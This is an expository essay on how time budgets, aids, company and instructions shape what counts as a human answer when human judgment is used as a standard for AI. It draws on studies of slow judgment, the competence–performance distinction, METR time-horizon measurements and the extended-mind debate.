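# Time, tools and deliberation conditions in the human reasoning standard

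## Why "what a human would answer" depends on conditions

In AI research, a human reasoning standard is the set of human answers, or human ways of reasoning, that people use as a point of comparison or a training target for an AI system. Several proposals for safe AI rely on such a standard, requiring the system to answer as a person would or to reach its answers by steps a person could take. But people answer the same question differently depending on how long they think, what they can look up and whom they can ask. Deliberation conditions are the factors like these that we hold fixed when we ask what a person would answer, and the standard is not well defined until someone specifies them.

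Suppose a student writing a thesis on recent Chinese history asks a classmate to rate a video lecture out of ten. After watching for 30 seconds, the classmate says 8 because the speaker is clear and the subject is relevant. After the full hour, the classmate says 7 because a few claims sounded weak. The classmate then spends five hours checking the lecturer's sources, finds that several do not support the lecture, and says 3. Each of these ratings could fairly be called what a human would answer, though all three come from the same person. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar case to separate fast judgments, which take about 30 seconds or less, from slow judgments, which may involve long reasoning, research and discussion.

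Evans and colleagues write a person's judgment as h(q, u, t), where q is the question, u the person and t one of three time limits. The rules of their tasks settled some other matters: people could search the web when they judged political claims, and could not when they estimated quantities. With those matters written into the function as well, the human answer becomes

h(q; p, t, a, c, d, i, s)

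where the seven letters after the question stand for the deliberation conditions.

| Symbol | Condition | In the lecture case |
|---|---|---|
| p | Person | A first-year student, or a historian of China |
| t | Time budget | 30 seconds, one hour, six hours |
| a | Aids | Nothing, a notepad, a search engine, a library |
| c | Company | Alone, or with classmates who argue back |
| d | Delegation | Whether the rater may hand the checking of a source to someone else |
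| i | Instructions | "Did you enjoy it?" or "Is it accurate?"; a score or a written review |
| s | Setting | On a phone at midnight, or in a paid study with an audit |

A person with company still does the work, though a friend may dispute the rating, whereas delegation hands part of the work to someone else, such as an assistant who checks one footnote and reports back. Even when all seven conditions stay the same, a person may answer 7 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, so h is strictly a probability distribution over answers. It can still serve as a standard, because a system can match a distribution or fail to match it.

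Leaving a condition unspecified does more damage. Without t, h has three values for the same lecture, so a designer told to "match the human rating" would have to output 8, 7 and 3 at once. Fixing t at one hour but leaving i open causes the same problem, because an enjoyable lecture need not be accurate. In practice, the training data then determine the model's output. Suppose nine in ten ratings in a training set are 30-second ratings of 8, the tenth is a source-checked 3, and the model isn't given the procedure behind each rating. A model that minimizes its average squared error, the measure Evans and colleagues used, will settle on 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, a rating the classmate never gave under any conditions.

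Cost tends to determine the mix of quick and careful judgments. A million source-checked ratings at five hours each would take five million hours of work, while clicks and likes are free. A designer who doesn't specify how much time people get is in effect choosing quick judgments.

The results of published comparisons between people and AI depend on the conditions under which the people answered. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues, who took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where physicians answer strangers' medical questions and put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. The physicians had written their replies without knowing that anyone would grade them for quality and empathy, so the 22% is a poor guide to how the same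 doctors would do in a clinic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that developers may claim scores "above human average" without defining the expertise of the humans. It asks developers to describe who the people were, how the human test differed from the AI's, and how the testers elicited the human performance.

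### Why designers want a human standard

Evans and colleagues describe a plan to build an AI system that makes the decision a human would make at every step. In a close variant, the system takes the steps a person would approve. The hope is that people can follow the system's reasoning, because each step is one they might have taken, and that the system stays within human intentions, because a person would not knowingly take or approve a step towards something they oppose. If a designer instead gives a system a goal and lets it find its own means, the designer may find out late that the goal was slightly wrong or that the means were ones no person would have considered. Evans and colleagues suggest that thousands of humanlike slow judgments per second could add up to superhuman ability and still leave people able to interpret what the system does. HCH, a scheme in which a person answers with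 help from imitations of themselves, builds on the same hope.

Evans and colleagues think the plan is promising only if the system imitates slow judgment. A faithful imitation of the classmate who has 30 seconds to answer would recommend bad lectures, for understandable reasons. But Evans and colleagues use "slow" to cover reasoning, research, experiments and talking with other people. Time, tools and access to other people therefore all change together, and a designer who asks for slow judgment still has to say how much of each to allow. The person matters too, since someone with bad intentions will approve bad steps however long they think.

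### Three readings of the standard

People who appeal to a human standard can also mean different things by it. On the observed reading, the standard is what people do under stated conditions, such as the classmate's 7 after an hour, lapses of attention included. On the limits-removed reading, it is what people could do without incidental obstacles, such as the rating the classmate would give after an hour of unbroken attention and with perfect recall of the opening. On the endorsed reading, it is the rating the classmate would stand by after reflecting on how to rate lectures. This can differ from the limits-removed rating because a perfectly attentive classmate might still reward a confident voice and, on reflection, wish not to.

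The limits-removed reading has a long history in linguistics. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. For Chomsky, linguistic theory concerns an ideal speaker-listener unaffected by memory limits, distractions and slips. Most readers stumble over "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", but with a pencil they can work out that the students recognized the boy and the boy pointed out the man. Chomsky rates a sentence with this subject high on grammaticalness, which belongs to competence, and low on acceptability, which belongs to performance. His definition of "acceptable" includes two deliberation conditions, that people understand the sentence at once and that they do so without pencil and paper.

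Two of Chomsky's cautions carry over to AI. First, speakers can be wrong about what they know of their own language, so their competence may differ from anything they would report or endorse. Second, a grammar, in Chomsky's account, describes what a speaker knows and leaves open how the speaker produces or understands a sentence. A system could therefore match human competence exactly while working in a way that no person could follow. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) accept this in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, arguing that a model that adds by a general method unlike the human one is still competent at addition. This seems right as a claim about competence, but a designer who wanted a human standard so that people could follow the system's steps would not get that from matching competence alone.

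Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, did much to bring the distinction between performance and competence into comparisons of people and machines. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor motor control may hide what they know. Firestone argues for similar caution when a machine fails. Before inferring that it lacks an ability, researchers should give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a task that suits it. The distinction remains in use for language models, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give it a section in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*.

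Some of Firestone's best cases show human answers changing when people have less time or a narrower set of permitted replies. Elsayed and colleagues altered a picture of a cat until several image-recognition networks, which processed it through a model of the human retina, classified it as a dog. People who saw the picture only briefly also called it a dog. Zhou and Firestone used patterns of visual noise that a network labels with high confidence as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. Someone free to describe the "crossword puzzle" pattern would probably mention bars on a swirling background, but when people had to choose from the network's own labels, they chose the same label as the network more often than chance would predict.

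Unequal instructions can also make people and machines appear to differ when they may not. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen later added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences.

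### Incidental limits and human reasoning

The limits-removed reading has to separate incidental limits from those that are part of human reasoning, and there is probably no neutral way to do this. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of what people recognize as human intelligence comes from three limits: short lives, a single brain's worth of computation, and no way to copy thoughts directly between brains. For example, researchers with enough computation have found a shortest solution of 20 moves or fewer for every position of a Rubik's cube, but those solutions have little structure and are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, working through subgoals such as finishing one side first, and their whole method fits in a short booklet.

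People need subgoals because their computation is limited, so a person with unlimited computation would not need them. This is awkward for the safety case, because subgoals are a large part of what lets one person follow another's solution. Griffiths notes that Go experts found some AI play alien because they could not identify the goals behind particular moves. A person with unlimited computation might well play the same way. Idealizing a human reasoner far enough may therefore remove the intelligibility that made human reasoning attractive as a standard.

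Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, point out that people almost always think with the help of something outside their heads, whether paper, a phone or a colleague. If so, a person reasoning alone and unaided is a rather artificial baseline, and a test that forbids notes adds a limit that people seldom face.

Researchers already disagree about particular limits. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting positions, which is separate from analogy and which those models did badly without a tool for running code. More data of the same kind would not settle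 this, because the two groups disagree about whether counting is part of the ability or only an obstacle to showing it.

Allowing human errors to be discounted carries a further risk. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. If every human mistake can count as an incidental slip, no observation will ever correct that picture. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) contains a useful corrective: if human competence exceeds human performance by less than linguists have tended to assume, human errors under properly matched conditions should count.

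The sensible response is probably to give up on neutrality. Millière and Rathkopf treat a demand as auxiliary when it is independent of the capacity that the researcher wants to measure, so what counts as auxiliary depends on the researcher's purpose. Designers can likewise say which limits they mean to lift, and why. Experimenters can lift some limits by changing the conditions, such as by letting the classmate sleep, providing a notepad or allowing another five hours. They can then observe the answer, and the limits-removed reading becomes the observed reading under better conditions. Perfect memory and unlimited computation would require changing the person. Nobody can run that experiment, so the resulting "human answer" is a theorist's extrapolation.

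### How two humanlike systems can disagree

Two hypothetical systems recommend lectures. System A reproduces the ratings that classmates give after 30 seconds, and System B reproduces the ratings they give after tracing the sources. A tester tries both on inaudible or off-topic lectures, for which fast and slow judgments agree, as Evans and colleagues observe. Both match people's ratings every time, so the tester calls both humanlike. The tester then tries a lecture that is well spoken and on topic but full of errors. System A rates it 8 and System B rates it 3. Neither has malfunctioned, since System A still matches h at 30 seconds without aids and System B still matches h at six hours with a library.

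Let C and C′ be two complete settings of the seven conditions. Even if the human answers h(q; C) and h(q; C′) are the same for every question q in a test set, they may differ on questions outside it. A bigger test of the same kind does not help, because a thousand inaudible lectures distinguish System A from System B no better than one does. The tester needs questions that people answer differently under C and C′.

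Time is only one condition that can produce such a pair. A system that learned from people choosing among fixed labels and one that learned from people's free descriptions could agree on every photograph of a school bus but disagree about Zhou and Firestone's noise patterns. In either case, the disagreement appears on unfamiliar material, where designers most want to rely on the standard. They need an imitation of human judgment for questions that no person has had six hours to look into, not for lectures that people have already checked. A clean record on easy lectures doesn't show whether a system will answer those questions like System A or like System B.

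## How thinking time changes human answers

How often systems like System A and System B will disagree depends on what extra time does to people's answers. More time could make people more accurate or only more confident. For example, someone may spend eight minutes growing surer of a political claim without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. On questions without an answer key, extra time could change people's answers with no agreed way to tell whether the new ones are better.

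### Estimates and political claims

The most direct evidence comes from the project that supplied the lecture example. Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 volunteers from social media who wanted to improve their probability judgments. In the first of two tasks, Fermi comparisons, people gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, or that the population of Moscow times the smaller angle between a clock's hands at 1:45 is less than 15 million. In the second task, they gave the probability that a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. Professional fact-checkers at Politifact supplied the correct answers for this task.

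Each person answered each question three times. On a Fermi comparison they had 15 seconds for a first answer, then 60 more seconds in which they could change it, then another 180. For political statements the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and people could search the web. Having the same person answer each time keeps differences in knowledge between people from being mistaken for the effect of time. But people had little time to search in the first 30 seconds, so the political results mix the effects of thinking longer and looking things up.

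Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones on average, though by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. Many people started at 50% and moved towards 0% or 100% as time passed, while those who started out confident seldom changed their answers. Evans and colleagues compare human thought to an "anytime" algorithm, which gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped and a better one the longer it runs. They add that the comparison doesn't always hold, because someone halfway through a long calculation may have no idea what the answer will be.

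In an earlier pilot, reported in Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment*, paid online workers answered each question under four successive time limits, from 5 to 320 seconds for Fermi comparisons and from 20 to 540 seconds for political statements. When each answer was counted as right or wrong, accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest on Fermi comparisons, but only from 56% to 65% on political statements. Confidence rose substantially on both. When Evans scored the same answers by squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes, people tended to improve with time on Fermi comparisons and get worse on political statements.

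It may seem odd that people could be right more often and still score worse. Suppose someone always gives probability c to the answer they favor, and is right a fraction a of the time. Their expected squared error is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

The term a(1 − a) depends only on accuracy, and it shrinks as a rises above one half. The term (c − a)² penalizes any gap between confidence and accuracy. A person who says 50% to everything has an error of 0.25. If extra time brings them to 90% confidence and 79% accuracy, their error falls to about 0.18. If it brings them to 90% confidence but only 65% accuracy, their error rises to 0.29, which is worse than if they had kept saying 50%. The 90% figure is invented, but the two accuracies come from the pilot.

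Reversals were uncommon. Evans counted how often a person moved from one side of 50% to the other between consecutive answers. For political statements, this happened 12% of the time in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth, and the Fermi figures were similar. Extra time mostly moved people from 50% to one side, or further in the direction they already leaned.

Evans and colleagues mostly blame the tasks for the small effect of time in the main study. A person who has no idea what a blue whale weighs may gain nothing from another three minutes without a search engine, and people dislike doing work that seems unlikely to help. Participants could also finish before the time limit, so a "slow" answer to a very easy or very hard question might have taken 30 seconds. In the pilot, most people used much less time than they had. The study therefore measures the effect of allowing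 more thought, which could be a good deal smaller than the effect of thinking more. Anyone who writes a time budget into a human standard has to choose between allowing more thought and requiring it. Evans and colleagues recommend that future studies use tasks that demand more research and in which each bit of extra effort improves the answer a little.

### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

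The purpose of collecting all these answers was to find out whether a designer could buy a few slow judgments, add many cheap fast ones, and train an algorithm to predict the slow judgments nobody had paid for. In the notation of the previous section, h(q, u, t) is the probability that person u gives to question q, with t equal to 0, 1 or 2 for the fast, medium and slow answers. The algorithm produces a prediction ĥ(q, u, 2) for each pair of question and person in a test set T, and its score is the mean squared error

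(1/|T|) Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

The algorithm's target is the answer a given person would give after the longest thinking time, including any mistakes. To simulate a tight budget, Evans and colleagues hid many of the slower answers from the algorithm. In the heaviest version, they removed both the medium and slow answers for 90% of question-person pairs and only the slow answer for another 7%, leaving 3% complete.

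Evans and colleagues tried several standard methods. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, predicts a person's answer from the answers of people with similar records. A regression model pooled everyone's answers to a question and followed how they changed over time. For comparison, they added a method that always predicted 50% and two "clairvoyant" methods that had access to the answer key.

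| Method | Fermi, no answers hidden | Fermi, heaviest hiding | Political, no answers hidden | Political, heaviest hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Collaborative filtering (best version) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Pooled regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Predict the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
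| Predict people's average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Hiding nearly all the slow judgments did little harm to the predictions, but this is weak evidence for relying mostly on fast judgments, because the fast and slow answers were so alike that predicting one from the other was not much of a test. On political statements, even the best ordinary method did only about a tenth better than always answering 50%.

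As the row for predicting the true answer shows, an algorithm that always did so was far worse at predicting people's slow judgments than one with no information. Squared error is the same in both directions, so these figures also measure the error of those judgments against the truth. The error was 0.216 on Fermi comparisons. On political statements, where people had up to eight minutes and a search engine, it was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. By this measure, a perfect imitation of those slow judgments would be nearly worthless as a fact-checker, so slow judgments aren't necessarily good enough to serve as a standard.

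Evans and colleagues diagnose two further problems with their data. The median person answered only five questions in each task, so real differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and the best two-thirds may not have differed in skill at all. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn what makes a question hard for people. The language models they tried in 2018 overfitted this small dataset. Current models start with far more knowledge, so this part of the diagnosis is probably out of date. The pooled regression ignored the wording of the questions and relied on other people's answers to them. Evans and colleagues point out that such a method can't handle a question no human has answered yet.

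### Brief looks at pictures

Perception is a cleaner case of time changing an answer, because people can't look anything up and hardly need to reason. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures that fool both networks and people, like those mentioned in the previous section. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise to cut off further visual processing. People then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "dog" or "cat".

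The alterations might only have made the pictures harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues used two controls. In one, they flipped the pattern of alterations upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount of visual noise the same. People made more mistakes with the upright pattern than with the flipped one. In the other, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane altered so that the networks classified it as a dog, and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". They chose the networks' label more often than chance would predict, which is hard to explain if the alterations only made the pictures harder to see.

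People with unlimited time to look generally still saw the original object in the altered pictures. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a longer look lets later stages of visual processing feed back to earlier ones, which the networks they used could not do. But they allow that people with unlimited time may be just as easy to fool with pictures built in some other way. They also show an altered picture, not used in the experiment, of a cat that already looked rather like a dog. The effect of the alteration is easy to see even after a long look.

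Two features of this experiment matter for a human standard. First, time to look and time to answer are separate conditions. Having two seconds to answer did not make up for seeing the picture for only 63 milliseconds. Second, Elsayed and colleagues had no source of correct answers other than people. They counted a response as a mistake when it differed from the label people gave the unaltered picture, and relied on unhurried viewers to confirm that the alteration had not changed what the picture showed. They were therefore judging fast answers against slow ones. They acknowledge that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labels. A designer who wants to treat a person's longest deliberation as correct faces a harder form of the same problem.

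### Whether deliberation corrects first intuitions

According to a familiar account of reasoning, people first have a quick intuition and then correct it with slower thought. In the stock example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. On this account, people who answer 5 cents usually thought of 10 cents first and then rejected it.

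The psychologists Bago and De Neys tested whether deliberation corrects wrong first answers by asking people to answer each problem twice. In *Fast logic?* (2017), people first answered against a deadline while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which left little capacity for deliberate reasoning. They then saw the problem again and gave a final answer, with no memory task and as much time as they liked. On problems of logic and probability, most people who ended up right had been right from the start. If correct answers usually came from deliberation fixing a mistake, most of these people would have started with a wrong answer. *The Smart System 1* (2019) reported seven studies of the bat-and-ball puzzle and again found that many of those who solved it had already done so in their first answer.

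Most people who began with the tempting wrong answer kept it, though some corrected it. Some of those who kept it may have used the extra time to defend their intuition, while others may never have reconsidered it. Each person's two answers aren't enough to tell which happened.

Deliberation did seem to help people explain their answers. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem immediately often could not say why their answer was right, but they could usually give the arithmetic after thinking it over. This matters for the safety case for human standards because, if designers want a system whose steps a person can follow, a fast judgment without those steps may be a poor target even when it agrees with the slow one.

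Bago and De Neys extended the method to moral dilemmas in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019). Most participants who chose to sacrifice one person to save several when they had time to deliberate had also chosen this under time pressure. Many psychologists had supposed that such people must first overcome an intuition against the sacrifice. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can show only that the extra time seldom changed people's choices.

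### Verdicts without an answer key

Many philosophers trust reflection to improve these verdicts. Byrd's *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* defines reflection as stepping back from a first response and consciously reconsidering it, and reviews the evidence that it shapes philosophical views. People who do well on puzzles like the bat and ball tend to differ from others in their moral, political and religious views, including among people with doctorates in philosophy. But these correlations don't show that thinking longer would change a given person's mind. Several have failed to replicate, and others proved less simple than they first appeared. For example, researchers first linked reflection to judging acts by their consequences, but later found that it also goes with judging acts by moral rules.

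Experiments that try to make people reflect are better evidence about the effects of thinking time than correlations are. Byrd describes the experiments' effects on philosophical judgments as underwhelming, and in a few cases the effect was the opposite of what the correlations had suggested.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem in different orders. In this problem, one must decide whether to let a runaway trolley kill several people or kill one person to stop it. Participants also chose between public health programs, described either by how many people would be saved or by how many would die. Both the order and the description swayed the philosophers at least as much as the other academics. Some participants had to wait before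 answering and were encouraged to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The wait did not reduce the effects, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues in question were no more resistant to them.

This design is useful because it needs no answer key. The right verdict about a trolley may be unknown, but it shouldn't depend on whether the outcome is worded as "200 saved" or "400 die". In terms of the seven deliberation conditions, a small change to the instructions changed people's answers, and a modest increase in time did not undo the effect.

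Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2022) tested the claim that quick verdicts on philosophical cases don't count because people haven't thought about them properly. *On Second Thought* reports five studies, with more than 1,800 people, that tried to prompt careful reflection in several ways, including making people wait and asking them to give reasons. Participants in these conditions reached much the same verdicts as those who answered under ordinary survey conditions.

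A defender of reflection can fairly object that philosophers use the word to mean weeks of reading, hearing objections and trying to state a principle that covers all the cases, which a forced pause in an online survey only faintly resembles. Byrd makes the related point that slow reasoning need not be reflective. A person can spend a compulsory wait thinking about something else. So the experiments may show that reflection does little, or that brief prompts produce little reflection. I think a designer can still conclude from them that moving from a few seconds to a minute or two is unlikely to change people's verdicts on cases like these or remove order effects. But a designer can't infer from them what a month of reflection would do, and no experiment could test much longer deliberations.

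### Work that lasts hours

Time matters far more on practical work, as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, showed in a comparison that is now mainly of historical interest. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) contains seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, such as making a piece of code run as fast as possible. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and AI agents, language models that can write and execute code, attempted the same problems. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 matched a strong solution prepared in advance.

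With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from each additional hour, coming out narrowly ahead with eight hours and scoring about twice as high as the best agent with 32. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they had results early on, when many of the experts were still learning the problem.

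The human result at 32 hours is the best of several separate eight-hour attempts, not one person's continuous work. The agents likewise split their time among many short attempts and kept the best. A person who worked on one problem for four days might have done better or worse than the best of four people with a day each. RE-Bench didn't test this, so its last comparison depends on the number of attempts each side got as well as on hours.

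METR's next measure turned human time from a condition of the test into its unit. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people with relevant expertise typically take, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3, then among the best models, it was about 110 minutes. The calculation fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

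P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, H is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals H, the probability is one half. With β = 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as H, so a model with an eight-hour horizon would be that reliable only up to two hours.

The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times come from skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as quickly as they can. They don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours, and someone familiar with the code might need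 much less. For most tasks, METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people fail but a lucky few finish in an hour could count as a one-hour task.

Critics have focused on the human side of the measurement. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is small and biased and that the tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. These objections weaken confidence in any single estimate more than in the trend across many models.

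METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimization tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. The lead that agents held at two hours in 2024 now extends to work that takes a person several days.

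Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment, though they are improving on those too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The time a task would take a person is likewise only part of what makes it hard for an AI agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents succeeded 46% of the time on the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of the time on those that would take four to eight. The differences between kinds of work were larger. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

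### What "human level" has to specify

On RE-Bench's seven problems in 2024, the same agents scored far above people, slightly below them or half as well, depending on the time budget. Both people and agents score higher with more time, so "human level" refers to human performance at a particular time budget, which usually goes unstated. If the two score curves cross, the choice of budget determines whether people or agents score higher.

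Giving people and AI agents equal hours is only one way to compare them. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person makes far more attempts in eight hours, while a buyer may care only about cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a cost comparison that METR ran on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models that could spend up to $10,000 per attempt were better value than people only for budgets below a crossover point, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. Newer models may well have moved that point, but the result of a cost comparison still depends on the budget.

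For judgments without an answer key, a time budget isn't enough to define "human level". If a model falls below that level at scoring philosophical arguments, readers would want to know who the people were and in what order they read the arguments, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order influences even professional philosophers. When answers can be checked, "human level" is easier to replace with a specific measure. For example, a report can say that a model succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled programmer new to the project 27 hours, though this leaves open how the model would compare with someone who had worked on the project for a year.

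## External aids and other people

Besides their experience, someone who has worked on a software project for a year has a year of notes, scripts that automate routine tasks, and colleagues who remember why an odd piece of code is there. Without this help, they might answer the same question differently or fail to answer it. A designer who wants a system to match the human answer therefore has to decide which aids and people to allow, and at what point an answer produced with help stops being the person's own.

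### Four kinds of aid

Aids differ in how much of the answer they supply. Notes store what a person has already learned or worked out. A search engine finds what others have written. A calculator or a program computes a result from inputs the person chooses. An adviser, such as a friend or an AI model, judges the question itself. The classmate who rates the history lecture could use all four.

| What the aid does | In the lecture case | What a designer still has to fix |
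|---|---|---|
| Stores | The classmate's own notes | When the classmate wrote them and how full they are |
| Informs | A search for the lecturer's sources | The date of the search and what it can reach |
| Computes | A program that counts the footnotes | The program, and whether the classmate can change it |
| Judges | A tutor or chatbot that rates the lecture | Which adviser, and whether the classmate must check the reasons |

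Specifying that a person reasons "with an adviser" leaves the answer nearly as open as before, because two competent advisers may give opposite opinions of the same lecture. This problem hardly arises for "with a calculator", since any two working calculators give the same product for the same pair of numbers.

A rough test of ownership is whether the person would notice if the aid gave a bad output. The classmate would probably catch a false entry in their own notes, or a program's claim that a one-hour lecture has 4,000 footnotes. But if a chatbot rated a sound lecture 3 out of 10 and gave plausible reasons, the classmate might well write down 3. By this test, ownership comes in degrees and depends on the person as well as the aid, since a historian of China would catch errors that a first-year student would miss.

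In practice the four kinds overlap. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, allowed its 36 human participants to use pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries. It barred AI tools, and its instructions listed both chatbots and search engines as such tools. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the links, so a person who only meant to look something up may get a ready-made judgment.

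### Whether an aid can be part of a mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that some aids are literally parts of a person's mind. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape by a quarter turn in imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, so the rotation helps them think as well as act. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the button does. The implant's work would clearly count as part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same job. The button's position outside the skull can't justify treating it differently, because the dispute is about whether the mind ends at the skull.

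Their argument about beliefs compares Inga, who has an ordinary memory, with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. Both decide to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, and both go there. One can set out the argument in five steps.

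1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind.
2. Her stored information counted as a belief because of its role: it was available when she needed it and it guided what she did.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook has the same role in his life.
4. The remaining differences don't affect whether someone has a belief. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could lose her memory. Otto has to read the address, but how retrieval feels to a person seems beside the point.
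5. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and part of that belief lay outside his head.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Someone who thinks a belief also requires a particular kind of inner process can accept that Otto's notebook is as useful to him as Inga's memory is to her, and still reject the conclusion.

Clark and Chalmers think only some aids qualify as part of a person's mind. They list four features of Otto's notebook: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily access the information, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed each entry in the past. They regard the first three as crucial and are unsure about the last. In 1998 they doubted that the internet would qualify, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many people with phones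 now fit that description. Other people can qualify too, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favorite meals.

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Adams and Aizawa object that being coupled to a mind, or interacting closely with it, is different from being part of it. The nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle without being part of it. Showing that Otto's notebook is part of his mind would require an account of what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa propose that cognition involves representations whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't come from social convention, and causal processes of the kinds that psychologists find in brains. They argue that, as far as anyone knows, such processes occur only inside brains.

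In a reply printed with their chapter, Clark points out that a single neuron doesn't think either, yet it belongs to a system that does. He and Chalmers had used coupling to explain how an object joins such a system, and had required a demanding kind of coupling. This seems a fair answer to the charge of fallacy, since the argument about Otto depends on what the notebook entry does for him and not merely on its connection to him. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also reject the charge, but think that cognition extends across a person and an aid only if the combined system takes responsibility for the meaning of what it does. The demand for an account of cognition still stands, though Adams and Aizawa concede that psychologists have no well-established one.

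A designer can leave this dispute open. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street. The two men give different answers when asked where the museum is. Clark and Chalmers attribute different beliefs to them, while Adams and Aizawa could say that two identical minds have read different notebooks. On either view, a complete description of the person's body and brain doesn't determine the answer, so a standard that specifies the person but not the aids is incomplete.

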